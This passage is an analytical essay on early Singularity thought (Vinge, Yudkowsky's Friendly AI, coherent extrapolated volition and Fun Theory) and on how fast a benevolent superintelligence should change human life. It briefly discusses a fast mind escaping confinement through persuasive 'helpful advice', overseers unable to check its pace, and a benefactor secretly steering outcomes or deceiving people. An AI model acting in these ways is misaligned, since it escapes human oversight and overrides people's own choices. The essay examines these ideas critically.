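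If people could follow what the new minds were doing given enough time, a patient benefactor could solve the problem by going slowly. But if the new minds are as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, a slower pace would not help, just as a dog could not understand a tax return even with a thousand years to study it. Vinge drew much the same distinction between "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, and "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. Limiting the pace of change suits the weak kind, but with the strong kind people might need a veto, or an explanation simple enough for them to use, more than they need extra years.

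Vinge came to argue that speed mattered a great deal. In a talk, Vinge (2005) contrasted a soft takeoff, in which the transition takes years and people may argue about when it began, with a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He saw many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff. He called a hard takeoff "a Very Bad Thing" because it would resemble an avalanche or an earthquake more than a social change, and nobody could plan for it.

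This is close to a pacing constraint, but his reasons were mostly about losing control. His examples of a hard takeoff were an innocent experiment with an unexpected side effect, a marketing coup and the climax of an arms race. None of them has a benevolent agent in charge, so we can't tell from the talk what he would have thought of a hundred-hour transition that a wise and kind machine had planned in detail.

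Vinge again recommended amplification, this time to help researchers keep up as the runaway came closer. He conceded that this might not slow anything down, though it could mean that somebody thought about the events. He also hoped that the internet would let very many people follow events and offer advice. This would be better than a transition that only the machines understood, but people who can follow events and advise on them may still lose their jobs and customs.

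### A year in 31 seconds

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the charity where Yudkowsky worked, stated the gap most concretely by comparing brains with computers in *What is the Singularity?*, which a blog reposted in 2010. Signals travel along the fastest neurons at 150 metres per second, while light travels two million times faster. Most neurons can fire no more than 200 times a second, while the chips of the time ran at two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. The institute concluded that it should be physically possible to speed up thinking at least a millionfold.

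A mind running a million times faster than a human one would live through a subjective year in about 31 seconds, and through the roughly 2,400 years from Socrates to the present in less than 22 hours. In *What about the Singularity?*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers imagines that his lab builds a human-level AI around noon one Friday and everyone goes off to celebrate without shutting down the computers. He assumes a speed-up of between a million and a hundred million times. Even at the lower figure, the machine would have had nearly 8,000 subjective years to itself by nine o'clock on Monday morning.

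Yudkowsky wrote down a series in 1996 that illustrates how quickly such a gap could open up. The philosopher David Chalmers (2016) quotes it as an example of an explosion of speed, which he distinguishes from an explosion of intelligence. Suppose that AIs as fast as humans need two years to double their own speed. The next doubling takes the same amount of work, but they now work twice as fast, so it takes one year. The one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to four years, at which point the speed would in theory be infinite.

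Three years into the series, the machines are only four times as fast as people, and a legislature might reasonably think it had time to study the matter. They pass a thousand times human speed about 34 hours before the series ends, and a million times two minutes before. An institution that waited for clear evidence would get it only in the last day or two. The series assumes that new hardware takes no longer to make than to design, which has not been true of any chip factory, so it works better as a warning about doubling than as a forecast.

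Suppose that a machine a million times faster than people is trying to help them. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) gave 150,000 human deaths a day as a reason for urgency. Here is how long the machine would wait, in its own time, for some ordinary human activities, and how many people would die in the meantime at that rate.

| Human activity | Human time | Machine's subjective time | Deaths meanwhile |
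|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a simple question | 10 seconds | 116 days | 17 |
| A night's sleep | 8 hours | 900 years | 50,000 |
| A public consultation | 30 days | 82,000 years | 4.5 million |
| One parliamentary term | 4 years | 4 million years | 219 million |

This benefactor could plan for a subjective century in 53 minutes, during which about 5,500 people would die. Ogburn doubted that anyone had enough foresight to prepare laws and customs before a change arrived, but a machine with subjective centuries to prepare might have that foresight, at least in part. Many more people would die while the machine asked people what they want and gave them time to get used to the result.

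The benefactor would therefore have a strong incentive to predict people's answers instead of waiting for them. Accurate predictions would be enough on the welfare reading, but not on the agency reading, because the people of a town do not make a decision when someone else correctly predicts how they would vote.

A fast mind can act slowly. It can think for a subjective millennium and then change one thing a year, and in principle it can wait as long as it likes. But the arithmetic shows that the machine would choose the pace, since people could neither match it nor easily check it. Vinge used the same million-to-one ratio to argue that slow human masters could not keep a fast mind locked up, because over years of its own time it would come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free. People would have the same trouble telling what a benefactor's good advice was for.

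The institute considered speed unimportant compared with the quality of thought. *What is the Singularity?* argues that people in the fifteenth century could not have predicted the twentieth, even though human brains did not change in between. Their descendants still adjusted, over some twenty generations. People can evidently cope with a future they could not have predicted if it comes slowly enough, which suggests that the institute dismissed speed too readily.

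### Shock levels

In 1999 Yudkowsky borrowed Toffler's term for a scale of "future shock levels", which ranked technologies by how startling people found them. *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, a notice from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, introduced the scale with the question "How much change can you handle?" It asked readers to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance", and said they had probably picked correctly if the lower levels seemed boring and the higher ones flaky.

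Yudkowsky later complained that people misused the scale by ranking themselves according to what fascinated them. In a mailing-list message, *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, he explained that he had meant it to measure what a person could "take in stride". Someone at level two should be able to think calmly about exploring the galaxy. He put New Agers at around minus three because pyramids could still impress them.

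For Toffler, future shock was an illness. On Yudkowsky's scale, it is a much milder reaction to ideas, and people can get over it. The scale measures how people feel about a description of the future, which doesn't show whether they could cope with living in it. A man may discuss galactic travel calmly and still be unable to cope when his trade disappears.

The scale offers a benefactor one useful idea, that people differ enormously in how much novelty they can take, so any single pace would bore some and overwhelm others. The Foresight Institute drew a different lesson and suggested moving people up the scale through careful wording. That might make them less frightened, but it would not give them more time to adapt.

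Yudkowsky hoped at the time that the transition would happen too quickly for people's fear to matter. In August 1999 another member of the Extropians' list wrote that getting through the Singularity would involve great turmoil. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: Singularity?* that this was untrue. The idea was that, with a worldwide computer network, the code for a self-improving AI and a poorly secured nanotechnology lab, it would all be over "before anyone has time to panic".

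This argument has some merit. People cannot riot during an event that lasts a second, and some of the difficulties of a transition do come from its long, confused middle, as Mead thought. But people still have to adjust to a very fast change after it happens. The overnight cure for ageing was also over before anyone could panic, and its troubles began the next morning. Whether adjusting afterwards is easier depends on the situation people find themselves in and on who is there to help them.

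### "As fast as possible"

*The Singularitarian Principles*, which Yudkowsky published on January 1, 2000 and revised in April 2001, describe people who want the Singularity and work to bring it about. The best outcome they describe is "endless growth for every human being", in intelligence and strength of personality, over a life without end. Such growth would at least prevent Vinge's tape loop. Yudkowsky didn't say how fast people would grow or discuss whether someone could grow too much at once.

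His motive was benevolent. He wrote that he was working to permanently end all child abuse, poverty, torture and old age. The Singularity Institute described its supporters in similar terms in "Why Work Toward the Singularity?". Technology Liberation Front's *Singularity Summit 09* (2009) quotes the opening, in which the supporters share a sense of being able "to win a victory for humanity".

Yudkowsky thought that humanity's best chance of survival was to create the Singularity "as fast as possible". He argued that someone would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that it was better for the superintelligence to come first because an intelligence can have a conscience. A delay would not change humanity's options, he thought, and people would die of old age in the meantime. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted to keep them alive. He also argued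 that governments would need force to delay the work significantly, and that this would drive it into secret laboratories, probably those of rogue states or terrorists.

Nearly all of these arguments are about when the Singularity should start. Once a friendly superintelligence exists, it has presumably won the race against the superweapon and no longer has to fear secret laboratories, so neither is a reason for it to remake the world at once. The argument about grandparents still applies, because people keep dying until someone stops it, but it supports only urgent medicine. A superintelligence that cured old age in the first week could take a century over everything else without more grandparents dying because of the delay. Yudkowsky's case for starting early is therefore compatible with a slow pace afterwards, though he did not say so at the time.

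In the *Principles*, he welcomed future shock in believers but feared it in everyone else. Thinking about the Singularity for long enough changes a person, he wrote, and ideally "our personalities take on some of the future shock of the dream". But he also called future shock, "or, more precisely, future panic", the single greatest danger, because a frightened public would demand laws against nanotechnology and then against AI. He expected "a madhouse" if the Singularity happened in public and took longer than milliseconds, because everyone who took it seriously would try to influence it.

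Public alarm could be evidence about whether a change is going too fast, though a politician with a bill to pass might also see it as something to get around. People who panic about a change may have noticed that they are about to lose something, and a benefactor would do well to find out what it is. The *Principles* come closest to this idea in a remark about AI that follows people's wishes. Even an enormous force of that kind "might still respect the choices of individual humans", and if it did, it would respect those of everyone.

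Yudkowsky later criticised his 2001 self. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he wrote that he might have flinched from slowing his momentum towards the Singularity, which had seemed "so right and so necessary". He also wrote that he never said "Stop", even after noticing how hard it would be to make an AI friendly. He regretted the risk of disaster, which is a separate matter from whether people could have kept up with a success.

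### Friendliness and volition

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (June 2001) was Yudkowsky's first long attempt to say what a benevolent AI would do. One of its quick summaries of the aim included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity".

Yudkowsky called his approach volition-based Friendliness, volition being what a person wills or chooses. Its negative side is to avoid causing involuntary pain, death or alteration, and to do something about them where they occur. Its positive side is to try to fulfil people's requests. The word "involuntary" is important, since on this account death might be bad only because people don't want to die. Yudkowsky suspected that individual volition might turn out to be the only part of Friendliness that matters, but said he couldn't be sure.

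He assumed that all this would happen very quickly. He recommended planning for a hard takeoff, in which an AI goes to superintelligence in "weeks or hours", partly for the same reason an engineer designs a bridge for heavier lorries than she expects. An AI that stays friendly through a sudden leap should also stay friendly through a gradual one. He also thought the sudden leap was the most likely case. He expected the AI to develop extremely advanced technology about as fast as physics allowed, and then to have nearly absolute physical power over the world.

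Yudkowsky proposed a "Transition Guide", an AI that would use its power to develop the dangerous technologies safely and "see humanity safely through" to life on the other side. He stressed that an entity could have unlimited physical power and never use it in a way that people would find obnoxious. Likewise, a machine that could remake the world in days need not do so. Yudkowsky did not draw that conclusion in the opening chapters, where he explains what Friendliness requires of an AI. He set no rule there that changes must wait until people can cope with them, and did not claim that changes beyond people's ability to cope aren't help. At most, respect for individual volition implies something of the kind.

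Under volition-based Friendliness, a fast change that causes a woman distress she never agreed to is involuntary pain, which a Friendly AI should avoid. If she asks for things to go more slowly, the AI should try to oblige. These requests can conflict when people share surroundings, since her neighbour on the same street may have asked for the opposite. The principle clearly forbids anyone to alter her without her consent, but it gives much less guidance on who may alter the street.

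Yudkowsky described one possible future, the "Sysop Scenario", that would get around this. A superintelligence acts as an operating system for all the matter in human space. It gives each person complete freedom within their own living space, and makes it physically impossible to kill, harm or alter anyone without permission. The woman could keep her surroundings as they were for as long as she liked. But many people would mostly want to keep their neighbours, and she couldn't keep hers if they had all left to become something else.

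Consent has a further weakness when change is fast. Yudkowsky quoted a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* about a society where nobody may intervene in a citizen's mind without permission. A citizen who goes mad can suffer for thousands of years, too damaged to authorise help. Yudkowsky inserted questions into the passage, asking whether the citizens hadn't seen this coming and couldn't have authorised help in advance. People overwhelmed by change may similarly be too confused to ask for it to stop. Leaving instructions beforehand, such as "slow down if I stop making sense of things", seems a sensible precaution. But the instructions have to cover changes that nobody has imagined yet, and someone has to judge when the condition has been met.

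Counting consequences is another way to derive a limit on speed from the book. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a planet where people fight politically over which side of the road to drive on. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller would ignore the ideologies and choose whichever side led to fewer accidents. He used the example to show that some moral disputes are really about facts. But if everyone already drives on the left and the right is slightly safer, a controller that counts accidents also has to count those caused by the switch, both on the day and in the following weeks as drivers drift back into old habits. It would give people notice and time to practise, then switch all traffic at once, because moving lorries before cars would put them on a collision course.

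An AI that cares about results already has some reason to consider the pace of change, without any separate rule, and that reason will sometimes favour a sudden change after a long preparation. Yudkowsky's discussion of safety margins also supports considering pace. Someone who always leaves for the airport half an hour early loses half an hour, while someone who arrives half an hour late loses the ticket and perhaps the day. A benefactor unsure how fast people can adapt could likewise leave a margin. But at 150,000 deaths a day, a half-hour delay would mean about 3,100 more deaths if the help would have prevented them all, so the margin has to bring enough benefit to justify the delay.

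## 2004: Yudkowsky's account of helping and his advice to go slowly

Yudkowsky's 2001 book asked a Friendly AI to respect people's choices, but people often choose badly because they don't know what they are choosing between. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to work out what it means to help someone in that position. He also advised humanity to go slowly, although he didn't make this a rule for the AI.

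### Fred and the two boxes

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but his helper knows it is in box B. Yudkowsky thought that simply handing over box A would not be helping, because Fred would predictably wish he had asked for box B. Yudkowsky now called Fred's choice of box A a "decision" and kept "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

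The helper could open both boxes and let Fred look, advise him to ask for box B, or just hand him box B. He could quietly move the diamond into box A, or destroy box A with a flamethrower. He could also let Fred make his mistake, so that Fred takes more care next time.

Yudkowsky doesn't rank these options. Most of them can end with Fred holding the diamond, so they hardly differ on the welfare reading of help, but they do differ on the agency reading. If the helper opens the boxes, Fred makes the choice himself and knows why it was right. If the helper secretly moves the diamond, Fred gets what he asked for but comes away thinking he is good at guessing. A benefactor who kept rearranging the world to suit people's requests would similarly leave them satisfied but rather ignorant.

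In the next, harder case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who is asked what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. Even a crash course would take years. He might come out of it with any of several answers, and today's Fred might not recognise the man who gave them. Yet some of his present wishes already apply. He may not know what a paperclip is, but he wouldn't want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips.

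A helper can explain the boxes to Fred in a few seconds, so letting him choose causes almost no delay. Fred would need years to learn to understand the code, so the helper must either wait or predict what he would say. Yudkowsky chose prediction and proposed that the AI should start from the "coherent extrapolated volition" of humankind. This is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together, where those wishes agree.

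### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky suggested some rough measures of how far to trust such a prediction. Spread is how unpredictable a person's volition is, as when someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one but complain indignantly if he didn't.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to them as they are now. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once someone explained, as he would about box B. At medium distance, he would need a long education and a lot of argument, after which the conclusion would seem obvious. Yudkowsky's example is a Fred who has decided to murder Steve. Fred says Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a reason to kill. A Fred who had outgrown the hatred would be horrified by the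 plan, so helping Fred doesn't include murdering Steve. At long distance, today's Fred would not understand his own volition at all.

Of these measures, distance is the most relevant to pace. A slower benefactor gives people time for the education and arguments that could lead them to understand and accept a medium-distance change. Going slowly is less promising for long-distance changes, because Fred might have to become almost a different person before he could follow the explanation.

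Yudkowsky thought that people helping one another should extrapolate each other's wishes only a short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision, because people are poor at extrapolating one another and too fond of meddling. Yudkowsky held a genie to a stricter standard. Suppose a genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, Fred tells it to stop answering back, and it grants the wish and kills him. Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between granting that wish and shooting Fred. The example seems right, but it supports only refusing a fatal wish. Imposing improvements Fred had never asked for would need another justification.

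### Stopping and steering

Yudkowsky argued that when the AI relies on distant or uncertain predictions, it should be more willing to prevent things than to promote them. He imagined an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. That may not be a good reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecake they have. Preventing something rules out a few possible futures, while steering people towards a particular future rules out nearly all the others, so a mistaken ban usually does less harm than mistaken steering.

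Yudkowsky also thought it should be easier to block a shared wish than to create one. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Suppose six in ten residents would mildly like their town rebuilt this year, and one in ten would be heartbroken. Under this rule the rebuilding could well wait, which protects the people who cope worst with change.

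Yudkowsky's preference for prevention limits how far the AI steers people, but it does little to limit how fast the AI acts. He wanted the AI to look for present customs that people will one day regard as crimes, as they now regard slavery. His candidates, not all of them serious, included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. An AI that closed every school at once would only be stopping something, but it would still throw most families into confusion within hours.

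Spread gives a better reason to wait. When humanity's future depends on decisions that people have not yet made and nobody can predict, the AI should leave the options open until they decide. In a remark quoted on LessWrong, Yudkowsky says that where extrapolation could settle in several places, the AI should keep acceptable avenues open and "not try to decide itself". The AI should wait even if people could cope perfectly well with any of the outcomes, because there is no answer yet for it to predict. Even a mind a million times faster than ours would have to wait. Spread gives no reason to delay anything that nearly everyone would predictably want.

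### A breathing space

Yudkowsky had several ideas about how life might go under such an AI, which he called a Nice Place to Live. The AI would choose background rules, something like laws of nature, and would not arrange every detail of individual lives. One current rule is that people age, weaken and die, which he called the "diametric opposite" of what he would prefer. People should be able to understand, predict and use the new rules, and there should be few enough to learn in a reasonable time. He thought this would make the world after the Singularity easier to understand than any modern legal system.

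This partly answers the worry that people would not understand Vinge's universe of benevolent gods. People lived with gravity long before Newton because things fell predictably. They might likewise live well under rules that a superintelligence had chosen for reasons they could not understand. The rules would also have to be stable, since even a very short list would be useless if it changed every month. Yudkowsky doesn't discuss how often the rules could change.

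Yudkowsky guessed that people would want the AI to settle for a good enough solution instead of looking for the best one. The AI would give civilisation "emergency first aid" and "a breathing space to grow up", while leaving humanity's work and future to humanity. As people became wiser and better informed, their decisions would come closer to their volitions, until they could settle matters by voting directly. The handover has no timetable, so its pace depends on how quickly people develop. One difficulty is that the AI's own predictions determine when people are ready.

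Yudkowsky was more reluctant to have the AI share its reasons. He suspected that it would hurt people if the AI argued with them or even displayed its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies. This is in some tension with wanting the rules to be understandable, because a woman could learn exactly how her new world behaves without ever finding out why.

Yudkowsky gave his most direct advice in an exchange with Christian Rovner, who worried that an AI guided by the majority could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky replied that he used to want to rule out even the smallest effect on a person without consent, much as in the Sysop Scenario of his earlier book, but now thought such a rule would destroy a good deal of human nature. If he had one piece of advice for humanity after the Singularity, he wrote, it would be "Take it sloooow". He wrote this for people who would be deciding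 how to change themselves and their society, not as an instruction to the AI, though it would be odd to give them this advice and then let an AI rush the same changes through.

### What he left out of the AI's starting procedure

Yudkowsky did not intend to build any of these ideas into the AI at the start. Its starting procedure, which he called the "initial dynamic", would only work out what people would want, including what kind of system they would want to replace it. The Nice Place to Live was his guess at what they would want. He left such guesses out because they would add complexity, might be wrong, and would be harder to remove later than to add.

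By Yudkowsky's own distinction, the pacing constraint is a prediction about people's wishes. If humanity's extrapolated volition were to rebuild everything within days, an AI that followed the initial dynamic would try to do it. This is a weaker protection than a fixed speed limit, but it is easier to defend because nobody in 2004 has to claim to know how fast people in a very different world should live.

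Yudkowsky had confused the two purposes when he wrote the essay. Two days later he inserted a passage calling it "already obsolete" and warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. He moved the rules about agreement and influence, along with the preference for prevention, into the Nice Place to Live. They might still appear in the initial dynamic, but only if they didn't make it too hard for people to agree on "large leaps forward" from the programmers' first attempt.

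Yudkowsky wanted people to be able to leap when they chose their system and to go slowly once they lived under it. A country can similarly adopt a new constitution overnight and leave most of daily life alone. But when the rules are as basic as whether people age, changing them suddenly also changes everyone's surroundings suddenly.

### America in 1800 and 2000

Yudkowsky advised people to go slowly, but he also argued that a better future is bound to horrify them. He imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from marriages between black and white people, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this. Others would be appalled that federal law overruled the white voters of each state. He thought something about life after the Singularity was guaranteed to shock us in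 the same way, "because things will get better".

If Yudkowsky is right, shock alone is poor evidence of harm. A terrible future would shock us too, and if good and bad futures shock people about equally, the shock doesn't help us tell them apart. The reasons for the shock may still help. A visitor from 1800 who is disgusted by a mixed marriage probably holds false beliefs about black people, and he might lose the disgust if he lost the beliefs. Yudkowsky's list of things that could horrify us also includes moving everyone's mind into a computer "whether they like it or not". Someone who objects to that because nobody asked her doesn't seem to be mistaken about any fact. A better test is whether people would still be horrified after a full explanation, which is roughly what distance measures.

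Slow change may do less to soften the shock of the future in a world without ageing than history suggests. America took two centuries to get from 1800 to 2000, and hardly anyone had to face the whole difference at once. The people of 1800 died without having to accept the result, and their descendants grew up with each stage as normal. People who no longer aged would have to change their own minds, which might take much longer than two centuries or never happen.

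It also matters whose shock is the reason for going slowly. Slavery continued in the United States until 1865, so a child born into it in 1800 would have waited 65 years for freedom, if she lived that long. Most of the Americans whom a faster abolition would have shocked were free. A benefactor who slowed down to spare their feelings would have left other people enslaved for longer, some of them until they died.

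Yudkowsky asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. The programmers might want to look at the predicted outcome before they let the AI go ahead. Or they might appoint a Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no. He didn't commit to having one. But he insisted that the programmers could switch off a running system but must not steer it, because steering would amount to taking over the world.

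Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, describes the same dilemma with ancient Greeks. If they build such an AI and look at the outcome it would produce, they may reject that outcome because nobody in it dies gloriously in battle. If they refuse on principle to look, a design fault may turn their world into paperclips. One suggestion is to put the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the judge rejects the outcome, so that nobody else learns anything they could use to meddle.

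A judge who can only answer yes or no cannot design the future, but also cannot answer "yes, but over a hundred years". A judge who saw a splendid end state and a dreadful transition would have to accept both or refuse both. Someone who cares about pace would want the judge to see the first ten years as well as the final result, and would want the AI to offer another schedule if the judge refused.

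### An alien gift

Samantha Atkins objected that, however well it worked, the AI would be a solution from outside humanity, an alien "gift" to fix what people could not fix themselves. She asked why humanity should not improve itself instead. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would give people breathing space to do so. He added that this was humanity solving its own problems "on a highly abstract level", because the programmers and their donors were human and had intended the result.

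The breathing space is a good answer, because people can hardly improve themselves while they are dying or in danger. The point about donors is much weaker. When a few people pay for a machine, the other six billion don't gain any control over it. Similarly, the missionaries who brought steel axes to the Yir Yoront gave them no say in how the axes affected their trade.

Yudkowsky had a deeper reason for denying that the AI was an outsider. In June 2004, he explained on a mailing list that the AI should regard its own decisions as an approximation of what extrapolated humankind would decide. On this view, a working AI is already controlled by people's better judgement, rather than being a servant that tries to satisfy their wishes. But Atkins could reply, as with predicted votes, that the actual people have still decided nothing.

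Her alternative also has risks. Arbital suggests that if an AI did nothing, people might spend a thousand years altering their own brains and accidentally leave everyone in permanent bliss. Self-improvement leaves the work to people, but they can still do it too fast, or take one pleasant step after another until nobody wants anything else.

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, welcomed the new theory because it no longer relied on undefined words such as "good" and "mistaken". But he thought it discounted politics before the Singularity, when actual people can still argue about the machine and vote on it.

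### Wishes that depend on the path

Yudkowsky's account depends on there being a fact about what Fred would want if he knew more. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* denies that there is one. It compares a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist who wants to prove an abstract conjecture. In other circumstances, the hunter-gatherer might have grown up to be a vegetarian mathematician. The post concludes that there is nothing he "really" wants underneath, because a large enough change in circumstances changes a person's values.

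One commenter replied that the extrapolated Fred is supposed to advise the present Fred and need not share his tastes, just as someone who has seen a film may recommend it without wanting to see it again. That is fair for films and hunting, but a Fred who became a mathematician might give different advice from a Fred who became a monk. Another commenter pointed out that an answer can depend on many conditions and still be an answer, which is true, but someone then has to choose the conditions.

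The Oxford researcher Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, made the problem clearer by describing a series of selves. Each wants to be more altruistic and extends its concern a little further than the last, from sentient creatures to all living things and then to everything. Every step looks like an improvement to the self that takes it, but the series ends with values that the first self would reject.

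In the comments, Yudkowsky imagined showing the series to a young AI as an example of what not to do. The AI asks him which step is the first one forbidden and what general rule forbids it. In a continuation by a commenter called cousin_it, the human isn't clever enough to answer and asks the AI to make him a little smarter. The AI asks for a general rule about which upgrades are safe.

Going slowly doesn't solve this. A community that takes a century over such a series of steps has many more chances to object, but each time, the last step has already changed the people who could object. Another commenter proposed limiting the size of the move. The AI would extrapolate only two or three steps from the present person, who could later raise or lower the number. The commenter preferred this to banning any values the person finds objectionable today, because under a ban a committed racist would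 stay a racist forever. The proposal in effect limits how fast people's values change. It seems a reasonable compromise, though somebody must still decide how big a step is.

The order in which people learn things also matters. One of Armstrong's readers noted that no brain can hold all knowledge, so the AI must choose what to tell people and when, and that a hundred heartwarming stories might make them care more about others. If the order can change what people want, the speed probably can too. Asking what people would want after growing up may therefore not settle the right pace, because the answer may depend on how fast they grew up. People rushed into a new world might come to love it, even if they would have turned back halfway had they been led there gently. A commenter on *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* remarked that not complaining afterwards is different from choosing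 willingly.

Nancy Lebovitz, another of Armstrong's readers, argued that many values come from experience, which limits how far anyone can extrapolate about experiences a person hasn't had. If so, people may need to live with part of a change before even a clever benefactor can tell whether they want the rest. This is a good reason to start with changes people can undo.

### The ageing cure by this standard

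For most people, the overnight cure for ageing is at short distance. The woman of 88 with a failing heart would say yes as soon as someone explained it. Some of those who would refuse might change their minds after long argument, and others never would. A background rule that nobody ages unless they choose to would respect each person's choice, at least about their own body, and anyone could learn it in a minute.

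Pensions, inheritance and prison sentences are different because it is hard to predict what people would decide about them, so Yudkowsky's account suggests leaving these decisions to people. But he also wrote that the rules should change now if people would "predictably scream later", and the collapse of pension funds is very easy to predict. The AI might therefore keep everyone fed and housed while legislatures argued about the rest, which would also count as first aid.

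Two of Yudkowsky's ideas conflict in the case of the healthy man of 25. A universal rule would end ageing for him on the same night as for everyone else. First aid goes to people in danger, which would favour staggering the cure by age. The essay doesn't settle which idea should take priority. Under either one, the 88-year-old gets the cure at once. She may need it to take part in the rest of the plan, since growing up into direct voting could easily take longer than the year or two she has left.

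### Lemonade

The later restatement returns to what it means to help someone, using drinks instead of diamonds as the example. If a friend asks for orange juice and there is none, you bring lemonade because you think she would want it if she knew. If there is juice but it is poisonous, bringing it isn't help. When two people are thirsty and you can bring only one kind of juice, Arbital recommends one that both like. If there isn't one, you find a juice that one of them likes and the other doesn't much mind, and toss a coin to decide who gets their way. If someone's pizza preferences are circular, a sensible option is to let them pick their own toppings and make sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

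These examples are as modest as first aid, but they describe what to bring people and leave open how quickly. The restatement is much more cautious about when to start, and treats coherent extrapolated volition as far too hard for a first attempt. It proposes that the first advanced AI carry out limited tasks that get humanity out of immediate danger. Its makers could agree beforehand to try the larger project with a second one. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky doubted that "baseline humans", people without enhanced intelligence, should try it at all, even with a long time to think. In 2004 he had expected the AI to give people time to grow wiser, but by 2023 he thought they would probably need to grow wiser before they built it.

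## 2008 and 2009: how fast life should improve in a good future

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a way for an AI to work out what people would want, but he offered only guesses about the answer. He had asked on a 2002 web page, "Singularity Fun Theory", whether people who lived forever would run out of fun. In late 2008 and January 2009 he wrote a series of blog essays, which he called Fun Theory, about what would make a very long life worth living and how quickly life should get better.

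In "31 Laws of Fun", his summary of the series, he wrote that people should get smarter fast enough to make sense of their old experiences, but not so fast that they can't absorb their new intelligence. This comes close to setting both a minimum and a maximum speed for change, and only the maximum is about whether people can keep up. Many of his other reasons for gradual change are about enjoyment or about people running their own lives, and slowing down doesn't always help with those.

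### A little better every year

Psychologists call people's tendency to get used to good things the hedonic treadmill. *[SEQ RERUN] Continuous Improvement*, a repost of one of the essays, gives the example of a new sports car that seems less wonderful after a month. Yudkowsky argued that emotions evolved to point an animal towards its next goal, and that an animal that stayed content would usually leave fewer offspring. He cited early studies in which lottery winners were, within a few years at most, no happier than average. People paralysed in accidents had adjusted more after six months than they expected to, but were still clearly less happy than other people.

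If people respond more to improvements in their lives than to how good their lives already are, a benefactor gives them much less pleasure by delivering every improvement at once than by spreading them out. Suppose a woman could have ten improvements to her house, and enjoys each for a month before she takes it for granted. If they all arrive this January, she has one very good month. If one arrives each January, she has ten good months over a decade. But she also waits nine years for the last improvement, and that delay matters much more if it is a stairlift than if it is a balcony.

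Yudkowsky considered removing the hedonic treadmill from people's minds, at least for good events. He hesitated because good events may be good partly by comparison with lesser ones, and because the change came close to tampering with boredom. So he asked whether people's surroundings could improve fast enough to keep ahead of the treadmill.

People tend to notice proportional differences, so he assumed that each year would have to be better than the last by some percentage, and these gains would compound. As a joke, he calculated that if someone had an orgasm every year that was 10 per cent better than their previous best, the brain chemicals involved would collapse into a black hole in less than 1,200 years.

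In the serious version, a person's mind grows to hold larger memories, and the fun available to it grows with the cube of its size. To have 2 per cent more fun each year, the person would need ten times as much matter every 350 years. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so Yudkowsky put the longest possible life at around 28,000 years. That estimate is too high because it starts with a mind the size of one atom. A human brain contains roughly 10²⁶ atoms, which leaves about 19,000 years, even if one person gets the whole universe. At 1 per cent a year, life could last about twice as long.

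This argument for slow improvement is that people can use up fun, not that they would struggle to cope with faster change. It depends heavily on the percentage rates of improvement. Yudkowsky noted that a mind growing by a fixed amount each year could last until the end of the universe in many versions of cosmology. One reader expected to be satisfied with big enough ups and downs, because human memory is so poor. Another suggested turning pleasure down too slowly for anyone to notice, as one can with the volume of a stereo, and then raising it in pleasant steps. People would feel that life was improving when it wasn't, and a benefactor who did this secretly would be deceiving them.

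Yudkowsky also mentioned twin studies in which genes, or something else that identical twins share, accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variation in happiness. If people always drift back to an inborn level of happiness, better surroundings will not make them much happier, however quickly those surroundings improve. In that case he would delete that tendency "without a qualm", although he usually preferred to change surroundings before minds. A reader objected that their low baseline was part of who they were and drove them to create things.

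### Ten upgrades to one brain

Changing minds has its own dangers, which Yudkowsky discussed in "Growing Up is Hard". The anthropologist Terrence Deacon had convinced him that the balance between parts of the brain matters as well as their size. Enlarging the frontal cortex, which is already relatively large in humans compared with other apes, may therefore not be a simple way to become more intelligent. In Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, much of the back of the brain is smaller than usual, while the frontal areas are roughly normal in size. People with the condition are often talkative and unusually friendly to strangers, but struggle with arithmetic and shapes. Deacon attributed this to signals from the front of the brain drowning out the others.

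Yudkowsky also noted that a subtle chemical imbalance or a lack of sleep can bring on psychosis. He argued that evolution had tested the brain only under a narrow range of conditions, so an upgrade that looks good in itself can upset parts that relied on those conditions.

The overnight cure for ageing had a similar effect on pensions, jobs and inheritance. But here the person who has to cope with the changes is also the one being changed, and someone whose judgement has gone wrong may be the last to notice.

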